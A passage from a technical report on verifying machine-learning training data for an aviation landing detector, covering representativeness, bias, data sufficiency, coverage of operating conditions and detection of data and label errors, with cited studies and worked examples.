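The total is 135. With three categories, a sample that followed the target would exceed 5.99 only one time in twenty, so the recordings clearly do not represent the expected wind. The last column shows that the mismatch is in calm and strong wind.

The result depends heavily on the size of the dataset. Forty landings in the same proportions (22, 14 and 4) would give only 4.5 and pass. If the generative tool produced 1.2 million examples with shares of 40.2%, 39.9% and 19.9%, the total would be 21 and the dataset would fail over a difference that hardly matters. The test also assumes that examples are independent, but generated copies of the same landings are not, nor are the thousands of readings within one landing. A team should therefore count landings rather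 than copies or readings, and set a limit on the size of the mismatch as well as running the test.

Testing one parameter at a time can also miss gaps in how conditions are combined. If 20% of landings should be in strong wind and 30% on wet ground, a dataset could meet both targets without any landings in both conditions. If wind and wetness were independent, about 6% of landings should have both, or 72 out of 1,200.

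The target is an estimate too. If it came from 100 days of records, 20 of them windy, the true share of windy days could plausibly lie between about 13% and 29%, so the recorded 10% would still be too low. With only 10 days of records, 2 of them windy, the range would run from about 3% to 56%, which is too wide to tell whether 10% was too low. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore reports representativeness as an interval instead of a single number. Its method infers the distribution of real conditions from limited data, and allows for uncertainty in the starting assumptions and for dependence between categories such as weather and road type.

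### Representative or balanced?

A representative dataset has the same proportions as the reference, whereas a balanced one has equal numbers in each class or condition. The two goals conflict whenever the real proportions are unequal, and the choice between them can change what a network learns.

Suppose, to simplify, that the landing detector has only two labels, Landed and Airborne, and that 5% of readings in service are Landed. An ambiguous pattern (low height, low airspeed and hardly any acceleration) occurs in 10% of Landed readings, after smooth touchdowns, and in 1% of Airborne readings, during slow flight close to the ground. The table shows how often a network would receive the pattern under each label.

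| Dataset of 10,000 readings | Pattern labelled Landed | Pattern labelled Airborne | Better answer for the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative (500 Landed, 9,500 Airborne) | 50 | 95 | Airborne |
| Balanced (5,000 Landed, 5,000 Airborne) | 500 | 50 | Landed |

A network trained on the balanced data would learn to answer Landed. In every 10,000 readings in service, it would report Landed 95 times while the aircraft was still flying, which is the hazard the detector must avoid. Representative training data are the right choice when the model's answers need to reflect how often each class occurs in service. Balanced data are useful when a rare class would otherwise have too few examples for the network to learn it, but the developers must then correct for the changed proportions. If one kind of error is much more dangerous than the other, the developers should also give it more weight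 in training, because neither kind of dataset does that by itself.

The trade-off is different for test data. Suppose 90% of landings in service are on dry strips, and the detector gets 1% of dry landings and 10% of wet ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. A representative test set would give about that figure, and a balanced one would give about 5.5%. But a representative set of 1,200 landings has only 120 wet ones, so its estimate of the wet error rate could easily be off by 5 percentage points. A balanced set of the same size has 600 wet landings, which reduces that margin to about 2.4 points. Developers can still calculate the overall rate from a balanced set by weighting the dry and wet results, provided they know the real proportions. A balanced test set is therefore better when a requirement sets separate limits for wet and dry strips, as the landing detector's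 does.

### Why bias often appears only after training

The network misclassifies one wet landing in ten, but its overall error rate of 1.9% doesn't show this. Breaking down the errors by subgroup does, and is usually the simplest check on a trained model. Inspecting the data before training might show that wet landings were scarce, but not whether the scarcity mattered, which depends on how hard wet landings are to classify and what the network learned from the dry ones.

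Accidental links are even harder to find by inspection, because nobody can check every combination of pixel values in a large image that might happen to predict the label. Training searches for such combinations automatically, since anything that predicts the label helps reduce the loss. The trained model can therefore reveal a link that no reviewer would have looked for.

Testing will expose the network's reliance on slope only if the test data break the link. If the developers hold back some of the 1,200 landings for testing, those landings are uphill too, and the reliance on slope causes no errors. Torralba and Efros demonstrated the problem by training a car classifier on each of six image datasets and testing it on all six. On a scale where 100 is perfect, performance averaged 53.4 on the dataset used for training and 27.5 on the others. Some of that difference reflects how hard the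 test images were, since in the equivalent experiment on detecting people, classifiers trained on two of the datasets did better on the other datasets than on their own. Even so, a good result on held-back data is weak evidence of good performance elsewhere.

A subgroup check also needs enough examples in each group, a record of each example's group, and correct labels. The labels were not correct in the case of a widely used American health-care algorithm.

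### A label that measured the wrong thing

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, these algorithms are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one used at a large academic hospital, with records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, excluding race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th for enrolment.

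The developers wanted to predict health needs, but the label they used was medical spending in the following year. Judged by spending, the algorithm treated Black and White patients alike. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' actual health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings showed the same pattern. The algorithm predicted cost accurately but underestimated Black patients' health needs, because they cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers attribute this lower spending to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

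To test whether the label was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Replacing the label with an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, from 48,772 to 7,758 (84%).

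The study's best-known figure, given in its abstract, is that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, information no real model would have, so the 26.7% from the retrained model is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

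Counts of diagnosed conditions are also a stand-in for health. People who see doctors less often may have unrecorded illnesses, so if Black patients had less access to care, the true gap in health could be larger than the measured one.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses the same case to test AEquity, a method meant to find such faults before full-scale training. AEquity could identify which of the three labels would lead to the least bias using only 1,024 patients (3% of the available data), with equal numbers from each racial group, but someone must still propose a better label for it to compare.

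### Guessing which dataset an image came from

If two datasets were both fair samples of the same world, nobody should be able to tell which one an image came from. Torralba and Efros tested this idea in an experiment called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets, then measured how often it correctly identified the source of new images. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Different subject matter explained part of this, so they repeated the experiment with cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Side views were heavily overrepresented in one dataset, and another had many racing cars.

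Liu and He repeated the experiment with three much larger collections of web images (YFCC, CC and DataComp), chosen because they were supposed to be diverse. A modern neural network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers, who could browse the training images as much as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets of images at random from YFCC alone. Networks could memorise which set each training image belonged to, but their accuracy on new images stayed at chance, as expected when no bias distinguishes the sets.

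The network's accuracy remained between 68% and 81% after Liu and He blurred the images, added noise, changed the colours or reduced the resolution. They concluded that it was using more than technical traces such as file compression. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed more of the information in the images. Networks reached 82.0% accuracy on the full images, 73.2% on the outlines of objects, 63.8% on a one-sentence computer-written caption and 48.5% on the average colour alone.

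*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) argues that most of the accuracy comes from image resolution. The three collections have images of different original sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces of the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and the networks assigned 74.6% to 83.1% of them to DataComp. Networks trained only on the distortions left by resizing reached 88% to 89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on ordinary images. When the images were instead grouped by content, without using dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 46.95% of the time.

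The resolution tests are convincing evidence that high accuracy does not require a difference in content. But the grouping method probably understates differences in content. If animals made up 30% of one dataset and 10% of another, the software would put all the animals in one group, and the groups would match the datasets poorly despite a real bias. The caption result also points to differences in content, since a short description is unlikely to carry traces of resizing. The true difference in content probably lies between the two figures.

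These experiments give the landing-detector team a way to search for features that predict a label for the wrong reason:

1. List what should be irrelevant, such as the slope of the strip, the recording date or the rounding of the numbers.
2. Train a small model to predict the label from those features alone. If it does better than chance, there is a link to investigate.
3. Change one of those features while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the main network's answer changes.

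The team could also train a classifier to distinguish recorded landings from generated ones. High accuracy would show that the generative tool leaves its own traces, but the team would still have to find out whether they matter. Low accuracy would be only partly reassuring, because the tool may have copied the recordings' biases. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each of the three web collections, and a network still identified the source collection for 77.6% of the generated images. This shows that generated data can inherit bias, but not that generation amplifies it, as Banks and Ashmore fear.

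### Can anyone verify that a dataset contains no bias?

The requirement that a dataset "does not contain bias" is impossible to verify if taken literally. Torralba and Efros point out that measuring a dataset's bias would require comparing it with the real visual world, which would have to be represented by another dataset that could also be biased. Two sets of examples can also differ in an unlimited number of ways, so no set of checks can cover them all.

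Bias has to be stated relative to a named target. Torralba and Efros acknowledge that it makes little sense to discuss a bias-free representation without specifying the observer and the task. For example, a dataset of landings can be a good sample of last year's operations in Kenya but a biased sample of next year's in Norway. Once the target is written down, verification means checking whether the data match it, and validation means checking whether it is the right target.

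When data concern people, the target must include a definition of fairness, because reasonable definitions conflict. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated equalised odds, which requires people with the same actual outcome to receive the matching prediction at the same rate in every group. The developer, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of the outcome in every group. No score can satisfy both when the groups' underlying rates differ, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. A duty to avoid bias, such as those in the EU's AI Act, therefore needs a stated measure of bias before anyone can check compliance.

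For the landing detector, the team could replace "does not contain bias" with four narrower requirements:

- The share of landings in each wind category is within 3 percentage points of the share in five years of records from the planned strips.
- On every surface, the label Landed begins within half a second of the moment that a reviewer identifies from video.
- Over both wet and dry ground, the light aircraft's altimeter and the unmanned aircraft's differ by less than 1 foot on average.
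- Reversing the effect of slope on Horz_Acc changes the network's answer for no more than 1 in 1,000 Landed readings.

The existing recordings would fail the wind requirement because their shares differ from the target by 15 percentage points for calm conditions, 5 for moderate wind and 10 for strong wind. The slope requirement applies to the trained network, so the team cannot finish checking for bias before training. The slope requirement also covers only a link that somebody already suspects, so the team should record what else it searched for and test the network on landings by the unmanned aircraft itself.

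## How much data is enough, and does it cover the operating conditions?

A dataset can match the proportions of the operating conditions but still be too small to learn from, or lack examples of an important combination of conditions. Banks and Ashmore include both the number and diversity of examples in sufficiency (D3), but each needs its own check. For example, another thousand landings on dry grass in calm wind would enlarge the landing detector's dataset but wouldn't teach the network about wet gravel.

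### How error falls as data grow

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of examples used to train it. Error usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and engineers often describe this with a power law:

E(n) = c + a / nᵇ

Here n is the number of examples and E(n) is the error. The constant a sets how high the curve starts, b sets how fast it falls, and c is the error that more data cannot remove. To estimate how much data it needs, a team trains the same model on several subsets of its existing data and tests each version on the same held-back examples. It then fits a, b and c to the results and reads off the n at which the curve reaches the target error.

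Suppose the developers hold back 300 of their 1,200 landings for testing. (All the landing-detector figures in this section are invented.) After training on 100, 400 and 900 landings, the network misclassifies 21, 12 and 9 of the 300, or 7%, 4% and 3%. A curve with c = 1%, a = 60% and b = 0.5 passes through all three points. On this curve, an error of 2% would take 3,600 training landings, an error of 1.5% would take 14,400, and no number of landings would bring the error down to 1%.

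If the last test had produced 10 errors instead of 9, the best-fitting curve would level off at about 2.7%, putting the 2% target out of reach. More subsets, and repeated tests on different random selections, would make the fit steadier.

Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, measured the error in estimates of how much data a model needs. In one example, their model needed 900,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to results from up to 600,000 images. The predicted accuracies were wrong by only 1% to 6%, but the estimates of the data needed were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000 images. Accuracy rises so slowly at that point that a small error in predicting it causes a large error in the estimated number of images.

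Lucas and colleagues found that the formula that predicted accuracy best could also give the worst estimate of how much data to collect. When they started from a tenth of ImageNet, following the formula with the lowest average error in accuracy would have meant collecting about 4.5 million images in the first round. The other formulas mostly underestimated how much data was needed. They recommend collecting data in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each, and aiming slightly above the target by a margin learned from an earlier task. In their simulations, this usually led to collecting between one and two times the minimum. For the landing detector, each round would require another flying campaign.

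Later work has improved the formulas but also found more cases they do not fit. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) uses a piecewise power law, which reduced the error in estimated data needs in most of its tests. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) examined learning curves for about two dozen standard algorithms on 72 tabular datasets. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from steady improvement with diminishing returns. Some rose to a peak before falling again, and others got worse with more data and never recovered. Power laws fitted these curves much less well than the rest. The proportion of such curves was 28% for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network that would suit the landing detector, although rescaling the inputs largely solved the problem.

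*Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Kruzel and Klein, 2026) offers the closest match to the landing detector's accelerometer data, using six public datasets of motion-sensor recordings to recognise what people were doing or where they carried their phones. A logarithmic curve, accuracy = a log(n) + b, fitted the results better than a power law. The study compared a curve fitted to only the two smallest of ten training sizes with one fitted to nearly all the results. The average deviation between them ranged from 0.2% to 43%, depending on the task. For one dataset, the curve fitted to two sizes implies an accuracy of about 138% at the largest size.

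Kruzel and Klein conclude that models often stabilise with less data than rules of thumb suggest, and that small pilot studies can therefore predict the total needed. The first claim may well be right, but they identified the stable point by comparing each early curve with the full one. A team running a pilot study does not have the full curve, so it could not tell whether its own error was nearer 0.2% or 43%.

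Medical results are similarly mixed. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025), the slope of the learning curve at about 50 chest X-rays correlated strongly with the model's eventual performance. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review of methods used in medicine, describes the accuracy of extrapolation as variable. A learning curve is therefore a reasonable way to plan a budget, but in a safety case it is weak evidence that the data are sufficient.

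### What a mathematical guarantee would cost

Statistical learning theory offers guarantees instead of extrapolations. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do in service than it did on its training data. If the training algorithm chooses among N possible models, a basic version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error in service ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

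The term ln N is there because an algorithm with more models to choose from is more likely to find one that fits the training data well by chance.

A small network with 1,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 22,000. With 1,200 landings, the bound limits the error in service to 304 percentage points above the training error, at 95% confidence. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, this limit is useless. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 111 million landings.

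The bound is loose because it has to hold for any data and for every model the algorithm might have chosen. Researchers have derived tighter ones, but Lucas and colleagues note that these are typically tight only as the dataset grows without limit, "if at all". EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, found that several bounds tested on aviation systems were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

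All these bounds also depend on assumptions about the data, and the basic version assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same conditions the system will meet in service. Landings by a different aircraft do not meet that second assumption, however many there are.

### How many test landings?

If the developers stop changing the network before they test it on new landings, there is only one model to consider, so N = 1 and ln N = 0. A few thousand test examples can therefore support a claim that millions of training examples could not.

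Suppose the detector must fail on fewer than 1 landing in 1,000. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n landings without a failure would be

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If the network failed in 1 of every 1,000 landings on average, the probability of completing 2,995 landings without a failure would be about 5%. After about 3,000 failure-free landings, the team can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the target failure rate gives the approximate number of failure-free landings required. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4,740 landings. If the developers retrained the network to correct the fault, they would have to restart the count because they would be testing a new model.

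Even if the team kept all 1,200 landings for testing and saw no failures, the result would support a failure-rate limit of only about 1 in 400. The 3,000 landings would support only an overall rate for the mix of conditions tested. Showing the same rate in each of the 48 combinations of conditions would take about 144,000 landings.

Counting readings instead would make 250 landings seem enough. The detector's earlier requirement allowed at most 1 in 100,000 airborne readings to be classified as Landed, which by the same arithmetic needs about 300,000 readings without an error. At 20 readings a second, one minute of flight per landing gives 1,200 readings, so 250 landings give 300,000.

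As with the chi-squared test, readings from one landing cannot count as independent, because they share the same strip, weather, pilot and sensors. If the altimeter misreads over wet ground, it will probably do so throughout the approach, and the network may get hundreds of readings wrong for one reason. If it reads correctly, hundreds of right answers likewise add little to the first. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

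effective number = total readings / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of readings per landing, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same landing, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 1,200 and ρ = 0.5, the 300,000 readings provide about as much information on the average error rate as 500 independent ones.

The same caution applies to training sets. Kruzel and Klein cut their recordings into one-second windows that overlapped by half. One of their datasets has 1.8 hours of recordings, enough for about 13,000 windows, but its learning curve runs to 350,000 "samples", which may be individual sensor readings. The recordings come from only 30 people. They also describe splitting the data between training and testing by window rather than by person. If the same people appeared in both, the curve would show how quickly a network learns about those people, but not how well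 it would work for someone new.

### Counting combinations of conditions

Combinatorial coverage measures the variety of a dataset rather than its size. It is the share of possible combinations of conditions that appear in the data. The measure comes from software testing, where some faults appear only when particular conditions occur together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Virginia Tech have adapted it to machine learning in a project described in NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*.

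For the landing detector, the strictest measure counts all 48 combinations of surface, wetness, wind and slope. A less strict one counts pairs of values, such as gravel with strong wind. There are 44 pairs: 8 of surface and wetness, 12 of surface and wind, 8 of surface and slope, 6 of wetness and wind, 4 of wetness and slope, and 6 of wind and slope.

Suppose the pilots made all 1,200 landings in the twelve combinations below, with 165 in each calm cell, 105 in each moderate one and 30 in each strong one.

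| Surface | Calm wind | Moderate wind | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | dry, level | wet, sloped | dry, sloped |
| Gravel | wet, sloped | dry, level | dry, level |
| Sand | dry, sloped | wet, level | wet, level |
| Snow | wet, level | dry, sloped | wet, sloped |

Every pair appears somewhere in the table, but coverage falls as the combinations get larger:

| What the team counts | Possible | Present in the data |
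|---|---|---|
| Single values | 11 | 11 (100%) |
| Pairs | 44 | 44 (100%) |
| Sets of three values | 76 | 46 (61%) |
| Full combinations | 48 | 12 (25%) |

The dataset's 1,200 landings include some on wet gravel, some on gravel in strong wind and some on wet ground in strong wind, but none on wet gravel in strong wind. The network may still work in that combination by drawing on what it learned from the other landings. Pairwise coverage gives no evidence either way, because it checks only that each pair of conditions appears in the data. Even so, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* describes pairwise coverage as what EASA anticipates, so the dataset could pass on that measure.

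Counting pairs is popular because the number of full combinations grows quickly. If the developers added five more conditions, such as light and visibility, with three values each, the number of pairs would rise from 44 to 299, but full combinations would rise from 48 to 11,664.

One example per combination may also be too few. In ordinary software, a single test with the right inputs is often enough to expose a fault, but Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that a model learns from repetition, so a combination that occurs once may have no effect on it. They therefore measured how often each combination occurred. In their pilot study on one dataset, uneven frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes harmed it, and adding data did not always remove the effect. These results make it hard to justify any particular minimum,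 so a developer who required 30 landings in each combination would still need to test whether 30 was enough.

Coverage can also compare two datasets. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues) proposes measuring the share of one dataset's combinations that are missing from the other, to help predict whether a model trained on one will work on the other. If the unmanned aircraft's first landings covered 20 full combinations, and 8 of those were missing from the light aircraft's data, the difference would be 40%. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) uses coverage to choose test images of handwritten digits that would be hard for a model.

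### Finding empty regions in continuous data

Height and airspeed are continuous, so engineers must divide them into ranges before counting combinations of measurements. Surface and slope already come in categories.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measured how well a dataset covered the operating conditions of a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided relative altitude into 100 ranges, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which makes 192,000 combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data fell into only 6,455 of them (3.36%). The simulations had not been designed for coverage, but the result shows that a large dataset can still cover a small share of the possible combinations.

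They then removed combinations they considered impossible or harmless. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close a gap of at most 320 feet in 6 seconds, so for cases with 6 seconds left they excluded gaps larger than 320 feet plus a 100-foot safety margin. A second rule excluded cases where the aircraft were already moving apart. The two rules left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001 (2.62%).

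Stefani and colleagues state that these rules discard no safety-relevant combination. The limit on altitude is convincing, but the second rule is doubtful. If two aircraft are moving apart, a wrong instruction to reverse direction could bring them together, and the test is meant to find out whether the network gives wrong instructions. They also acknowledge that covering a combination means only that the data have exercised it. The network may still give the wrong answer there.

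Rob Ashmore and a co-author, Hill, had proposed a simpler version of the idea in 2018, under the name "Boxing Clever". It divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and counts the training examples in each. Specialists in the subject then look at the empty or sparse boxes and decide what they mean. For the landing detector, five ranges for each of the four sensor readings would give 625 boxes. An empty one might have any of these explanations:

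- It is impossible. The aircraft cannot fly steadily at 300 feet with no airspeed.
- It is possible but missing, such as a fast pass 5 feet above the strip. The team should record some.
- It occurs only when a sensor fails, so whether to fill it depends on the faults that the detector must handle.

The boxes depend on sensor readings, so they can reveal gaps that no list of weather and surfaces would show. But a full box can still be missing a condition. If wet ground makes the altimeter read 40 feet after touchdown, those readings may fall into a box already full of ordinary approaches. The count would look sufficient even if the dataset had no wet landings, so the team needs both the boxes and the list of conditions.

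Other methods draw a boundary around the data instead of using boxes. The simplest is a convex hull, the shape a tightly stretched sheet would make around all the points. Stefani and colleagues note that the hull doesn't reflect how densely the points fill it, so it wouldn't reveal a hole in the middle of the data.

### What happened when EASA's project tried the methods

The MLEAP project, which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis carried out for EASA, tested ways to assess completeness and representativeness on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The team reviewed over 80 references and identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. It tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and then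 on the aviation data.

No method could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors. The team found that all of them gave "fuzzy" information, which an expert had to interpret carefully. Methods for tables and images gave useful results, but those for speech did not. Two attempts to correct for unbalanced data in the collision-avoidance task did not clearly improve how well the model generalised.

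The team still considered the results encouraging and dismissed few of the methods. It recommends using the operational domain to specify what data to collect, then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing. This is sensible, but it doesn't give an assessor a number at which to declare a dataset complete. A developer who reports 100% coverage has to explain which combinations they counted and why those were the right ones.

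### Conditions that nobody listed

A coverage figure depends on which conditions are listed. The landing detector's list omits long grass, standing water, blowing dust and the weight of the aircraft. A dataset could cover all 48 combinations of the listed conditions without including a landing in long grass, which might soften the jolt of touchdown.

A longer list of driving situations helps, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that no list can be complete, and calls for tests to cover all the essential situations named in the design. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes the conditions that engineers designed a vehicle for from those it encounters on the road, and leaves measuring the gap between them to future research.

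The same work suggests a partial check of the list, in which a team measures how much of the data the list covers. If reviewers watched video of 100 landings and found something important in 15 of them that the four headings could not describe, the list would need more headings. The check works only for conditions that somebody has recorded, so the team should repeat it once the unmanned aircraft is flying.

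Where data are sparse and hard to collect, the team can restrict the system's use. For the landing detector, Banks and Ashmore suggest that if recordings are missing for some conditions, operators could avoid flying the aircraft in those conditions until the team has collected more. Pilots already understand this kind of operating limit from limits on crosswind.

The limit has to be simple, and a rule allowing only the twelve covered combinations would be too hard to follow. The aircraft could land on dry, level gravel in a strong wind, but not on level grass in the same conditions. The developers would do better to choose a simple set of conditions and collect the missing data for it. For example, if they allowed only dry strips in calm or moderate wind, there would be 16 combinations, of which the dataset covers 4. Collecting 30 landings in each of the other 12 would take 360 flights, compared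 with 1,080 for all 36 empty combinations.

Operators also need to know whether the aircraft is within the limit. They can check a wind forecast before take-off, but they may not know whether a remote strip is wet, and rain may start during the flight. The limit is also unreliable if the records used to set it are wrong. Writing about US Navy weapons in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, Nagy (2021) argues that buyers cannot identify and certify operating limits without confidence in the quality of the training data. If somebody had logged wet landings as dry, the team could approve the aircraft for conditions the network had hardly seen.

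Software could apply some limits automatically. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes measuring how many types of road context appear in a route planner's training data, and a vehicle could use such a record to recognise unfamiliar roads. A car can often slow down or stop when it reaches one, but an aircraft that meets unexpected rain still has to land, so the landing detector would need a fallback, such as an operator who confirms touchdown from a camera.

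## How are errors in data and labels found?

Coverage figures are unreliable if the underlying records contain errors, so a team must also check the records for correctness (D4). This criterion has a syntactic part, which concerns formats, units and ranges, and a semantic part, which concerns whether the values and labels are true. Banks and Ashmore expect simple analysis tools to handle structure and ranges, but describe the semantic part as more challenging.

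### Checking the format with a schema

A schema is a written list of what each field in a dataset may contain. The landing detector's schema might look like this (all the landing-detector figures in this section are invented):

| Field | Type | Unit | Permitted values | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vert_Acc | Decimal | g | −5 to 10 | None |
| Horz_Acc | Decimal | g | −3 to 3 | None |
| Height | Decimal | Feet | −5 to 2,000 | Up to 2% of readings |
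| Airspeed | Decimal | Knots | 0 to 150 | None |
| Label | Text | – | In_Air, On_Approach, Landing, Landed | None in training; absent in operation |

The second of the two records below fails two checks. Its height is out of range (some instruments output a number such as 9,999 when they have no reading), and "Approach" is not one of the four labels.

| Vert_Acc | Horz_Acc | Height | Airspeed | Label | Result |
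|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.05 | 300 | 60 | On_Approach | Passes |
| 0.02 | −0.05 | 9,999 | 60 | Approach | Fails |

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a tool called TensorFlow Data Validation that checks each new batch of data against a schema. The tool calculates summary statistics for the batch, such as the range of each field and the share of missing values, and lists any that break the schema. It can also check records one at a time. A person then decides whether to correct the data or the schema. In TensorFlow's tutorial, which uses Chicago taxi records, a new batch contains a payment type that isn't in the schema, "Prcard", and the developer adds it.

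The tool can draft a schema from existing data, but the TensorFlow team expects users to review it. The taxi tutorial shows why, because its final schema accepts both "3201 - C&D Cab Co Inc" and "3201 - CID Cab Co Inc", which look like the same company with one name mistyped. The tutorial also allows up to 10% of company names to fall outside the list. That may be harmless for taxi companies, but the same tolerance for landing labels would let up to 10% of them be invalid.

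A schema that is too strict causes false alarms, which engineers may learn to ignore. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested an automatic method for checking batches of data at a large technology company. Its precision (the share of alarms that point to a real problem) was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

The landing schema has a unit column, but a height recorded in metres instead of feet would still pass, because 300 feet is 91.4 metres and 91.4 is also a permitted value. TensorFlow's list of detectable anomalies includes wrong types, missing fields and values out of range, but no general check of physical units. Comparison with an earlier batch would probably reveal a whole batch in metres, because its heights would be less than a third of the usual ones, but a single record in metres would be much harder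 to find.

### Processing data the same way in training and in operation

For training data, compatibility with the target computer (D8) means in practice that the aircraft's computer must prepare sensor readings the same way the developers' computer did. Otherwise the network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, even if every training value was correct.

*SysNoise* (2023) shows that common image decoders produce slightly different pixel values from the same file, partly because some use a faster method that may sacrifice quality. A model's accuracy drops when it is deployed with a different decoder from the one used in training. Resizing and colour conversion can cause similar mismatches.

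Image classifications can also vary between phones. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites experiments in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on one or more phone models, partly because of image compression and processing. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), five phones classified the same stored photos, and their results rarely differed. The researchers suspected that the few differences came from how the phones decoded the files, rather than from their processors.

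*Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* warns that software can also distort audio and other time-series signals by clipping peaks or making the timing irregular. If the unmanned aircraft's software clipped acceleration at 2 g, for example, a hard touchdown would look like a gentler one.

Comparing the distribution of each field in training with its distribution in operation can reveal a mismatch. In a case from Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues' *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), this comparison revealed values in the operational data that never occurred in training. The values differed because separate programs had produced the two datasets, one writing a text field in lower case and the other in mixed case. Converting the training values to lower case measurably improved the model.

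Distributions can also differ without any error, for example because a month was windy. A parity test avoids this problem by giving two versions of a system the same inputs and comparing their outputs. *Predicting Upcoming Stuttering Events from Three-Second Audio* (2026) compared the exported versions of a speech model with the original on 50 random inputs, then ran 72 comparisons on three iPhones, all of which passed. Random inputs test the model's arithmetic well, but they bypass the microphone and the software that prepares the sound. The landing-detector team should therefore replay raw sensor signals through the aircraft's computer and compare the four prepared inputs as well as the final classification.

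### Finding labels that are probably wrong

A reading labelled On_Approach passes the schema whether or not the aircraft was on approach. Confident learning uses a model's predictions to choose which labels reviewers should check against the video first. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a procedure that works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to estimate the probability of each label for every example in the fourth. Repeat until every example has probabilities from a model that did not train on it, since a model may simply memorise the wrong labels in its own training data.
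2. Set a threshold for each class. This is the average probability of that class among the examples that carry its label.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them. If it differs from the given label, the example is a suspect.
4. Rank the suspects by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. The lowest margins come first.

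Suppose the landing detector has only two labels, Airborne and Landed, and the models give these probabilities for eight readings:

| Reading | Given label | Probability of Airborne | Probability of Landed | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airborne | 0.98 | 0.02 | No |
| 2 | Airborne | 0.96 | 0.04 | No |
| 3 | Airborne | 0.94 | 0.06 | No |
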